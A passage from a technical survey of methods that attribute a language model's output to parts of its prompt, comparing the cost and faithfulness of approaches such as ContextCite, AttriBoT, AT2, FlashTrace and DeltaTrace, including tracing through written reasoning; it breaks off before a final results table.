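More recent measurements come from Pramanik and colleagues, whose method, HETA, scores each prompt token for one target token. The score combines how much attention flows from the prompt token to the target, how sharply the target's slopes change around the prompt token's embedding (the curvature), and how far masking the prompt token shifts the model's prediction. They also tested a version that needs less computation because it simplifies the curvature calculation and splits the text into overlapping 512-token windows. These are their results on one A100, with times converted to seconds per text.

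| Model | Stated length in tokens | Time, full method | Time, cheaper version | Peak memory, full method | Peak memory, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,024 | 0.31 s | 0.18 s | 24.0 GB | 16.1 GB |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,024 | 0.46 s | 0.25 s | 53.2 GB | 31.7 GB |
| Phi-3 14B | 1,024 | 0.52 s | 0.28 s | 47.0 GB | 30.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2,048 | 2.36 s | 1.24 s | 74.5 GB | 49.7 GB |

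I doubt that these times are for texts of the stated length. Masking each of 1,023 tokens in turn takes 1,023 forward passes, which for GPT-J is about 12.6 quadrillion operations per text. An A100 at its theoretical peak would need 40 seconds for them, or about 20 if it reused its computations for the unchanged text. Pramanik and colleagues report under half a second, and they give exactly the same time for GPT-J at 512 tokens as at 1,024.

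One explanation is that the stated length is an upper limit and most of the texts were far shorter. Texts of about 100 tokens would fit the reported time, and the paper's example stories run to about 50 words. The comparison between the full and the faster version may still be sound, but the absolute times are a poor guide to the time a long prompt would take.

All of these times are for a single target token. Pramanik and colleagues say that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens. The masking doesn't have to add to that growth, because one masked run gives the predictions at every position. The curvature term does, because it takes absolute values before adding anything up, and summing the targets first fails for absolute values just as it does for gradient lengths. At 0.31 seconds per target, Qwen2.5 3B would need 26 minutes for an answer of 5,000 tokens.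 The actual time would be longer, because each successive target has more text before it.

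## Ways to compute the scores with fewer model runs

Occluding every token of a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 forward passes because each pass tests a single deletion. The simplest way to reduce that number is to delete larger pieces. Scoring the sentences of a 50-sentence prompt takes 50 passes, and most of the methods below were designed to score sentences. But a long document has hundreds of sentences, and scoring words still takes 1,000 passes. Researchers have therefore tried deleting many pieces in one run, reducing the compute each run needs, inferring influence from numbers the model already computes, and estimating the effects of all the deletions together from random disturbances of the prompt.

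### Deleting half the text at a time

LIME needs more altered prompts than the prompt has words, unless most of its coefficients are zero. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) assumes that most of them are zero.

Their method starts from a stored answer and a text of $d$ sentences. For each sentence, it flips a coin to decide whether the sentence stays. The result is a list $v$ of ones and zeros, with a one for each sentence that stays. The model then runs on the shortened text and returns the probability $f(v)$ of the stored answer. After $n$ such runs, the method looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

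$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)} - b - w\cdot v_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the linear formula predicts the runs. The second part, a LASSO penalty, increases with every nonzero weight, so a sentence gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that increase. The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score of sentence $j$. The formula predicts the logit, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, because a linear formula can produce values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. For a long answer, whose probability is tiny, the logit is practically the same as the log-probability.

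In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite scored the sentences with 32 runs, while occlusion would have needed 99, one for each sentence and one for the intact text. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability. Removing both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one separately, which a linear formula can capture.

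The assumption that few sentences matter seems reasonable for short targets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. In news summaries and in questions about Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sentences was small even when the text was long, and regression with the penalty needed fewer runs than ordinary regression to predict the effect of new deletions. But they counted relevant sentences for one statement at a time, and a summary with twenty statements may depend on a different sentence for each. In that case, 32 runs are too few to estimate so many weights at once. When the assumption fails, the penalty shrinks small but real influences to zero.

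ContextCite also measures something slightly different from occlusion. Each run removes about half of the text, so some runs lack both "awful" and "dreadful" in the film review described earlier. If either word is enough for the verdict, a linear fit to the output gives each word ½ before the penalty shrinks it, while occlusion gives both zero. However, ContextCite's scores describe the model's behaviour on texts with about half their sentences missing, which may be quite unlike its behaviour on the whole text.

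### Making each run cheaper

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the arithmetic needed to compute occlusion scores. The simplest method reuses the results for the text before the deletion, which leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. This halves the arithmetic when the text is much longer than the answer, but it saved only 8 per cent in the previous section's example, where the answer was 5,000 tokens long.

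The other ways to reduce computation change the scores. One is to remove each paragraph in turn, keep only the paragraphs whose removal hurts the answer most, and then occlude each sentence within those. For a text of 10 paragraphs with 10 sentences each, full occlusion takes 100 passes over 99 sentences each, or 9,900 sentences in total. Removing each paragraph in turn takes 10 passes over 90 sentences each. If we then keep the top two paragraphs and discard the rest, occluding their 20 sentences takes 20 passes over 19 sentences each. The total is 1,280 sentences, about an eighth as many.

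This method works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. The method would fail on a text that states the same fact in two paragraphs. Removing either paragraph leaves the fact in the other, so both score near zero and the search may discard them.

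Using a smaller stand-in model saves more computation. The large model writes the answer, and a small model from the same family computes the occlusion scores for it. The small model's confidence in the answer has to fall after roughly the same deletions as the large model's, but it doesn't have to be capable of writing the answer itself. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in place of the 70-billion one cuts the arithmetic by a factor of almost nine, and a 1-billion-parameter model cuts it by a factor of 70. On HotpotQA, scores from stand-ins of 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model.

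However, these scores strictly describe the small model. A large model may have learned in training who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, while a small one can answer only from the document. The heat map would then show a dependence on the document that the large model doesn't have. A partial remedy is to use the stand-in only to discard unlikely sources and score the rest with the large model. In the HotpotQA test, keeping the half of the sources that the stand-in scored highest still discarded 10 per cent of the important ones. This also reduces the speed-up. With 100 sources, an 8-billion-parameter stand-in and half the sources kept, it falls from almost nine to 2.8 by the formula in *AttriBoT*.

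Combining these methods multiplies their savings. Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of more than 300 times over plain occlusion for models of 70 and 72 billion parameters answering questions about supplied documents. At that speed, explaining an answer took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. A 1-billion-parameter stand-in with stored results gives a speed-up of up to 140 times, so a paragraph search needs to contribute only a further factor of just over two to reach 300. To measure accuracy, they computed the large model's exact occlusion scores and used a statistical test to pick out the unusually high ones. They then checked whether the fast method ranked those sources at the top. By this measure, their approximations beat earlier methods. The measure is useful for someone looking for the two or three passages behind an answer, but it is a weak test of the accuracy of the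 remaining scores.

TracLLM (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also narrows down a long text step by step. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes it as an informed search with a step that removes noise from the scores. For example, we could divide 1,000 sentences into 10 blocks, score the blocks, keep the best five, split each in half and repeat. We would reach single sentences after about eight rounds, using about 80 scores instead of 1,000. As with the paragraph search, the search never returns to a block it has dropped.

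### Learning to read attention weights

Whenever a language model generates text, it computes attention weights, which resemble attribution scores. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the tokens before it, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. Averaging the weights over all heads gives every prompt token a score with almost no extra computation, but in earlier tests with ContextCite, these scores were accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others.

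Heads differ a lot in how useful they are. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head in layer 19 put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances the model mentioned in the sentence being explained. Two other heads put theirs on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Their method, AT2, therefore learns how far to rely on each head:

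$$a_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $i$, averaged over the answer tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's learned coefficient. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients, which are the same for every prompt.

To train AT2's coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked a random half of the tokens in each of 2,000 example prompts, 32 times per prompt, and recorded the probability of the stored answer each time. They adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the logits of those probabilities. Training took the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 runs uses 32 passes for every explanation, so AT2 saves computation overall only after about 2,000 explanations.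 The coefficients must be trained separately for each model because the heads differ.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested how closely AT2 matches the effects of real deletions, comparing it with the ContextCite procedure at 32, 64, 128 and 256 runs per example. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four summarization and question-answering datasets. One test masked the five highest-scoring sources and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. Another checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with a substantial number of runs, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average of attention did poorly. It also beat gradient norms throughout. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

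AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass if the intermediate results from generating the answer are still in memory. These times were measured with Llama-3.1-8B on an A100. By those figures, a backward pass took several times as long as a forward pass, so gradient methods may be slower in practice than the number of operations suggests.

AT2 loses some detail in exchange, because it uses only the attention directly from the answer to a source. If the model combines two facts at a later word of the prompt and the answer attends to that word, AT2 credits the word rather than the facts. The sign of a score is also hard to trust, because each head has one fixed coefficient. As in the earlier example, a head that attends to "Palm Coast" may raise the probability of golf and lower that of hiking, but its contribution to the AT2 score has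 the same sign in both cases.

AttnTrace, another method from 2025, uses attention without training any coefficients. By default, it runs the model 30 times, each time on a random 40 per cent of the text, and averages the strongest attention weights within each passage. Each attention head's weights sum to 1, so two passages with the same content have to share that total when both are present. In many of the 30 runs only one of them is present, which is a plausible reason to prefer AttnTrace to a single run on the full text, though it needs the repeated runs that AT2 avoids.

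### Estimating every deletion from the same runs

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, take a mathematical route and prove how many runs it needs. They let a token be partly deleted. A number $w_i$ between 0 and 1 reduces the attention that the model can pay to token $i$, where 0 leaves the token intact and 1 removes it. The target becomes a smooth function $\phi(w)$. The full prompt gives $\phi(0)$, and deleting only token $i$ gives $\phi(e_i)$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The function has a Taylor expansion around the full prompt,

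$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}[w] + T^{(2)}[w,w] + T^{(3)}[w,w,w] + \dots$$

One backward pass gives the linear term $T^{(1)}$ for every token, and using that term alone amounts to a gradient method. The later terms correct for the curvature that gradient methods miss. The quadratic term is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, or a million entries for 1,000 tokens. But deleting a single token involves only the diagonal entry that pairs that token with itself.

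Random vectors can estimate the whole diagonal without computing the table. Suppose the table is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and one model run can return the product of $T$ with any vector. The vector $(1, 1)$ returns $(3, 4)$. The vector $(1, -1)$ returns $(1, -2)$, and multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the vector gives $(1, 2)$. The average of $(3, 4)$ and $(1, 2)$ is $(2, 3)$, which is the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries cancelled because their signs flipped. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which lets the same run, called a sketch, serve the cubic and higher terms too. To get the products, they compute how the gradient itself changes in the random direction. The algorithm then finds the tokens with the least certain estimates and deletes those one by one to get their exact values.

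The theorem relies on an assumption called stability. Write $\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F$ for the size of the degree-$r$ term, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The function is stable if, for every $B > 0$ and every degree $r \geq 1$,

$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for some function $\alpha$. The proof uses this at $B = 4$, where $\alpha(4)$ has to be finite. The bound on the terms then shrinks by a factor of four with each degree, so effects that many tokens have jointly must be weak overall. Under that assumption, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every one of the $n$ estimates lies within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ of the true value. The number of runs is at most $n$ or a constant multiple of the following expression, whichever is smaller:

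$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

Once the prompt is long enough, the number of runs no longer depends on its length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a constant probability of failure, no procedure limited to queries of this kind can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

The constants in the proof are large, however. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1/16 and $\delta$ to 0.01 in its formulas gives about 19,100 sketches and 360 exact deletions. With those settings, the algorithm would delete every token in turn on any prompt shorter than about 19,500 tokens. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so far fewer sketches may be enough in practice. Each sketch also takes more computation than a forward pass, since it tracks several orders of derivatives in complex arithmetic. The error bound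 is in units of $\alpha(4)$, so a guarantee in terms of log-probability requires knowing $\alpha(4)$ for the particular model and prompt.

In the only experiment, Llama-3.2-1B read 12 short passages and answered a question about a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, which only the seventh passage mentioned. Liaw and colleagues evaluated that passage exactly and used eight sketches for the other eleven, repeating the procedure 128 times. The estimated size of the terms fell over the four degrees they measured, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an older kind of sketch. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that deleting all 12 passages directly may be faster. The method is promising for very long prompts, but no experiment has yet shown that it saves computation on one.

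### Speed and quality on the same conversations

Most published speed-ups were measured with different models, texts and baselines, but Tang and colleagues ran several methods on the same hardware and the same conversations between a user and an assistant that calls software tools. The conversations average about 2,100 tokens in ConFETTI and about 7,100 in TauBench. For chosen phrases in the assistant's replies, the benchmark records which earlier turns the information came from, which turns those drew on, and so on back to the user or a tool.

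They applied each method once to the phrase, and also repeatedly, starting with the phrase and then moving to each turn the previous step had picked out. In one TauBench conversation, an airline assistant promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single step gave the top score to the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. Repeated steps led back through an earlier decision on eligibility to the customer's health problem and the insurance entry in the booking.

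The table shows times on one A100 and quality averaged over four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Link F1 combines the share of recorded links between turns that a method finds and the share of its proposed links that are correct. Origin recall is the share of original turns that a method reaches. The text-similarity method compares the wording of the phrase with that of each sentence, without running the language model.

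| Method | ConFETTI, one step: time | Link F1 | Origin recall | TauBench, repeated: time | Link F1 | Origin recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.05 s | 26.7 | 58.5 | 0.16 s | 14.7 | 76.5 |
| Average attention | 0.2 s | 38.4 | 33.7 | 1.2 s | 52.5 | 86.9 |
| AT2 | 0.2 s | 40.2 | 39.1 | 1.4 s | 54.5 | 86.2 |
| AttnTrace, 30 runs | 3 s | 24.5 | 46.8 | 17 s | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| ContextCite, 64 runs | 9.5 s | 38.1 | 39.1 | 70 s | 48.6 | 78.2 |

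Running times depend mostly on the number of forward passes. They also increase with the length of the text. For example, a single step of ContextCite takes 25.5 seconds on TauBench and 9.5 seconds on ConFETTI. Tang and colleagues measured the ContextCite and text-similarity times only on Qwen2.5-7B.

The faster methods do not give worse results here. AT2 takes about a fiftieth of the time of ContextCite and does at least as well in a single step on ConFETTI. With repeated steps on TauBench, it does better on both measures. AttnTrace is slower than AT2 and finds far fewer of the links, although in a single step it finds more of the origins. Among the better methods, the choice of method matters less than how it is used. On ConFETTI, average attention with repeated steps reaches a link F1 of 70.3 in 0.6 seconds, while ContextCite with a single step reaches 38.1 in 9.5 seconds. Part of that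 gain comes from a fixed rule that links each tool result to the request that produced it. Adding only this rule to a single step of average attention raises its link F1 to 56.7.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ContextCite. The median ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences, so 64 runs are too few to determine all the weights without the penalty. Sixty-four runs is also not much less than the 78 that plain occlusion would take.

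The benchmark also measures where information came from, which may differ from what influenced the model. Text similarity finds more of the origins in a single step than any method that runs the model, even though it can't measure influence. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, so the tested models were explaining text that another model had written. Language models also produced the recorded links, and people checked a sample and settled some disputed cases. The results are good evidence that scores needing few or no model runs can find supporting passages, but weaker evidence that those scores are faithful to what influenced the model.

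These results come from scoring whole sentences. In a small test with Llama-3.1-8B on 62 ConFETTI phrases, scoring single words lowered the link F1 of repeated average attention by about 16 points. Attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words, and scoring whole sentences smooths out those peaks. A word-by-word heat map made from raw attention is therefore likely to be noisier than the table suggests.

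### Whether the approximations inherit errors

A fast method can look accurate when the scores used to test it contain the same mistakes. The tests of ContextCite, AttriBoT and AT2 largely avoid the simplest version of this problem because they compare the fast scores with actual model runs on altered text. Liu and colleagues computed exact occlusion scores for models of 70 billion parameters to measure the error in their approximations.

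Exact deletion scores also have faults, and a good approximation reproduces them. If "awful" and "dreadful" both score zero under occlusion, a perfect version of AttriBoT produces the same zeros faster. ContextCite would give each word a positive score and so score lower in a test against occlusion, even though its answer is arguably more useful. Whether one method is "more faithful" than another therefore depends on which deletions the test uses as the reference.

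Of the three, AT2 is the most likely to be favored by its own tests, because its training and its main tests both rely on masking random tokens. On those tests it consistently beats average attention. Against the links in *Tokengeist*, which don't come from masking, a single step of AT2 is 1.8 points better than average attention on ConFETTI and 0.7 points worse on TauBench. With repeated steps on TauBench, it is better for three of the four models but 12 points worse for Llama-3.1-8B. These mixed results would be expected if part of AT2's advantage on the masking tests came from being trained on masking, but they could equally mean that the recorded links are a poor guide to influence.

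Other evidence for AT2 doesn't depend on masking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used its scores to discard the less important passages from HotpotQA prompts, then had the models answer again. Over 4,000 questions, the new answers matched the known correct ones more closely, and the improvement was larger than with a 32-run surrogate or average attention. If the scores only reflected quirks of masking, they would probably not have helped the models answer correctly.

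Anyone who can run the model can check a single explanation with a two-pass version of the deletion test. The first pass deletes the five highest-scoring sources together. If this barely lowers the probability of the stored answer, the heat map is highlighting the wrong text. The second pass restores those sources and deletes the lowest-scoring half of the prompt. A large fall in probability means that the explanation has missed something. The test can also catch a pair of redundant words that occlusion scores at zero, provided that both are in the deleted half. Some of the fall may come from damage to the prompt, so it helps to compare it with the fall from deleting a random half.

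## Answers reached through long written reasoning

Most of the tests described so far used short answers to questions about a document. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes using thousands of tokens. This reasoning changes what an explanation means and how much compute it takes, because the final answer follows directly from the reasoning, and the prompt affects the answer mainly through it.

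Suppose the prompt is "The ferry leaves at 14:10 and the crossing takes 50 minutes. Explain briefly when it arrives." The model writes "Departure is 14:10. Adding 50 minutes gives 15:00." and then answers "15:00". We could delete a prompt word, keep the notes and score only the answer. We could keep the notes and score the notes and answer together. Or we could let the model write new notes from the shortened prompt and compare how often it still answers "15:00". These are invented scores for two deletions:

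| Deleted word | Answer only, notes kept | Notes and answer, notes kept | Answer only, notes rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | 0.02 | 6.24 | 4.55 |
| briefly | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

If the notes are kept, deleting "14:10" cuts the answer's probability only from 0.99 to 0.97, since the notes still contain the time. The deletion cuts the probability of the notes themselves from 0.5 to 0.001, because nothing else in the prompt suggests that time. If the model writes new notes, the probability of "15:00" falls from 0.95 to 0.01. The word "briefly" affects the wording of the notes but not the arrival time, yet it gets a sizeable score when the notes are part of the target.

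### How the notes take up the score

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Qwen-3 8B in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. In their task, variable tracking, the model must follow a chain of assignments, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, hidden in filler text. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80 to over 90 per cent.

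The study also measured recovery, the share of the known evidence tokens that appear in the top 10 per cent of the ranking. Recovery fell from 26 per cent when the model answered directly to below 10 per cent when it reasoned first.

The reasoning's share of the scores rises partly because longer reasoning contains more tokens. A method that spread its scores evenly over 1,000 prompt tokens and 5,000 reasoning tokens would give the reasoning 83 per cent. The fall in recovery is more informative because Pan and colleagues ranked only the prompt tokens, so reasoning tokens couldn't take the top places from the evidence. The ranking of the prompt tokens themselves got worse, as would happen if the model now took its facts from the reasoning and used the prompt mostly for the question and the required format.

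However, these figures come from a single prompt, which can't establish the size of the effect, though its direction is plausible. The main text gives the attribution method as AttnLRP, which passes a score backward through the model by rules that preserve the score's total, but an appendix gives perturbation (masking tokens one at a time) as the method behind the recovery figures.

### Following the score back through the notes

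If the answer depends on a reasoning step and that step depends on a prompt sentence, an explanation can pass the step's score on to the prompt sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, from December 2025, introduced CAGE, a method that does this for every generated sentence. CAGE can use any ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on each earlier sentence in the prompt or response. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated sentence's scores sum to 1.

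Put these shares in a table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of sentence $j$ in producing sentence $i$. The entries of $A^2$ add up all the chains with two links, those of $A^3$ all the chains with three, and so on. The total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum stops after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward through the text. To explain a passage of the response, one adds up its rows of $Y$ and reads off the columns for the prompt.

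Suppose a note depends on prompt sentence P with weight 0.8 and on sentence Q with weight 0.2, and the answer depends on the note with weight 0.7, on Q with weight 0.3 and not at all on P. Direct attribution gives P a score of zero and Q a score of 0.3. CAGE gives P a score of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and Q a score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

On arithmetic word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence", tracing improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, by 40 per cent on average. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. For Qwen 3 8B, tracing raised coverage from 0.230 to 0.425 when the underlying method was perturbation, but left it practically unchanged with integrated gradients. The measure assumes that every relevant sentence should matter about equally, but the model may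 not use them that way.

The deletion test doesn't depend on that assumption, and CAGE beat direct attribution on it in every combination, though by varying amounts. On MoreHopQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, CAGE lowered RISE (lower is better) for Qwen 3 8B from 0.305 to 0.230 with perturbation, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 with attention and integrated gradients combined.

Multiplying shares along a chain can also assign credit wrongly. Suppose a note reads "Captain Lee's timetable gives 14:10", and the answer uses only the time. At sentence level, the answer depends on the note, and the note depends on the prompt sentence that introduces Captain Lee, so that sentence receives credit for the arrival time. Dropping negative scores is also a problem, since a passage that counted against the answer can't be shown as opposing it. CAGE drops them because, with negative and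 unnormalised scores, its totals exploded or flipped sign as they passed through the chain.

CAGE needs scores for the whole response, including the influence of each note on later notes. Perturbation takes about 250 forward passes for a 50-sentence prompt and a 200-sentence response. A token-level version would take thousands.

### FlashTrace's two steps

Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace traces tokens instead of sentences and avoids a separate calculation for each target token. It computes its scores from vectors that the model already produces. In each layer, an attention head adds a weighted sum to every token's vector. Source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a transformed version of token $j$'s vector.

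To score a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$, FlashTrace computes how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

The size $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $y$. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing $z$ from $y$ reduces the size from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. If $z = (-1, 0)$, removing it increases the size to 5, and the score is set to zero. FlashTrace therefore has no negative scores. Its scores measure how much of a source's representation reaches the target, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a causal effect.

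An older method called IFR (information flow routes) uses the same proximity for one target token at a time. For a span $S$ of $M$ tokens, that means comparing vectors for every pair of source and target. FlashTrace first adds up the target vectors, $Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i$, and then uses the fact that $v_j$ is the same for every target:

$$Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

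It adds the attention weights, which are single numbers, and computes each source's vector once. The score of source $j$ in that layer is the proximity of $Z_{j \to S}$ to $Y_S$, and the method normalises these scores and sums them over heads and layers. For $N$ tokens of context and vectors of length $D$, this reduces the number of operations per layer from about $MND$ to $N(M + D)$. As with the gradient lengths discussed earlier, opposing target vectors can cancel because they are added before their size is measured. Pan and colleagues list this as a caveat but saw no harm from it in their tests.

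This first step explains the answer, and most of the score lands on the notes. Let $w^{(0)}_t$ be the score of reasoning token $t$. For the second step, FlashTrace makes the reasoning the new target and weights each of its tokens by that score:

$$Y^{(1)} = \sum_{t \in T} w^{(0)}_t\, y_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of reasoning tokens. The same shortcut works with the weights included, so each repeat takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Write $w_I^{(k)}$ for the scores of the prompt tokens after $k$ repeats and $\rho_k$ for the share that falls on the reasoning. The final scores are

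$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \dots$$

Suppose the first step gives 0.9 to the notes, 0.09 to the question and 0.01 to the evidence. Explaining the weighted notes then gives 0.6 to earlier notes, 0.1 to the question and 0.3 to the evidence. The total is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28 for the evidence and 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for the question. The remaining 0.54 stays on the notes and is discarded unless the step is repeated. Pan and colleagues used one repeat in all their main experiments.

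For a target of 5,000 tokens and a prompt of 100, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five A800 processors, while IFR, the fastest baseline, took over 38 minutes. The paper's claim of a 130-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. IFR computed 5,000 separate explanations in that time, at about half a second each. Gradient times input would be a harder baseline to beat, because it can explain a summed target with one backward pass, as described in the section on cost.

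The advantage shrinks when the target is short. On HotpotQA with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6.

A more direct test of the shortcut compares FlashTrace with exhaustive tracing, which explains every reasoning token separately and then combines the results. On MoreHopQA, exhaustive tracing took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. FlashTrace's deletion scores were slightly worse, with a RISE of 0.128 against 0.116 and a MAS of 0.205 against 0.193, but the difference seems acceptable for a method about fifteen times as fast.

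The second step's effect on the scores is less clear. On the same data, RISE was 0.127 with no repeat, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, while MAS went from 0.209 to 0.205 and back to 0.209. Pan and colleagues write that one repeat significantly improves faithfulness, but these differences are tiny. Averaged IFR scores had a RISE of 0.146, so FlashTrace already had most of its lead over IFR before any tracing through the notes.

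Tracing did move score from the notes to the prompt across 100 MoreHopQA examples. The deletion test may miss this shift because it ranks only prompt tokens. Even a large transfer doesn't change RISE if the order of those tokens stays the same.

Pan and colleagues also describe two kinds of failure. When many tokens each contribute a little evidence, each token's score is small, and important tokens can drop out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also receive higher scores than their meaning warrants. They advise treating the scores on such tasks as a rough indication of where to look.

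### Explaining the whole response as one change

DeltaTrace, published in October 2026, instead makes the notes part of the target by default, so none of the score goes to them rather than to the prompt. Liang and colleagues run the model forward twice over the same stored response, once with the real prompt and once with all the chosen source tokens masked. One reverse pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the source tokens.

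An ordinary backward pass uses the slope at the real prompt, which predicts the effect of tiny changes. Masking is a large change, so DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, which avoids the error from saturation. If a quantity inside the model goes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and a function of it goes from $h_0$ to $h_1$, this slope is $(h_1 - h_0)/(a_1 - a_0)$.

Attention needs an extra rule because the attention weights $P$ and the vectors $V$ they multiply both change. DeltaTrace uses the averages of the two runs, marked with bars:

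$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the real one, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 4. Their product then rises by 2.2, from 0.2 to 2.4. The rule assigns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 of this to the change in value and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 to the change in weight, which add up to 2.2. Using slopes taken at the real prompt would give 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

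Repeating this through every layer gives each source token a vector of slopes $m_i$. With $e_i$ for the token's embedding and $e_{\text{mask}}$ for that of the masking token,

$$A_i = m_i \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{mask}}), \qquad \sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x_{\text{masked}})$$

The scores are signed and add up to a measured change, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Other ways of dividing the change would give the same total. In the example, a rule that used the masked run's weight and the real run's value would assign 0.6 and 1.6 instead of 1.2 and 1.0, which also sum to 2.2. Liang and colleagues chose the averages because they treat both orders of change equally, which is also the idea behind Shapley values.

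In a comparison on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds with a peak memory of 18.8 gigabytes, while FlashTrace with one repeat took 12.2 seconds with a peak of 21.5 gigabytes. The two methods differed more in their deletion scores, measured by RISE. On the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Its RISE was 0.232 on the MATH problems, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, and 0.070 on MoreHopQA, compared with 0.128.

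Part of this lead probably comes from what each method is set to explain. The deletion test in both papers measures the probability of the notes and answer together. DeltaTrace explains that same quantity for this test, while Pan and colleagues' versions of IFR and AttnLRP explain only the answer tokens. MATH and MoreHopQA require written reasoning, so the notes account for much of the probability being tested.

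The choice of target can change a single method's score a lot. When Pan and colleagues had FlashTrace explain only the last token of its HotpotQA responses, its RISE score rose from 0.033 to 0.214. Neither paper reports IFR or AttnLRP with the notes included in the target on these reasoning tasks, so we can't tell how much of DeltaTrace's advantage would remain.

FlashTrace did better on the deletion test in the three tasks that ask for the numbers belonging to several different keys. With eight keys, its RISE was 0.352, against 0.429 for DeltaTrace. But DeltaTrace recovered more of the inserted evidence on that task, 13.6 per cent against 7.7. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently on the same examples.

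Recovery is also low partly because a method may select only a tenth of the tokens. If the eight inserted sentences have 20 tokens each, they make up 160 of the prompt's 1,024 tokens, and no method can recover more than 64 per cent of those 160.

### Two results for the same task

The papers' results differ most on variable tracking, the task where the notes were first found to take up the score. The table gives recovery for Qwen3-8B in per cent, with the number from Pan and colleagues first in each pair and the number from Liang and colleagues second.

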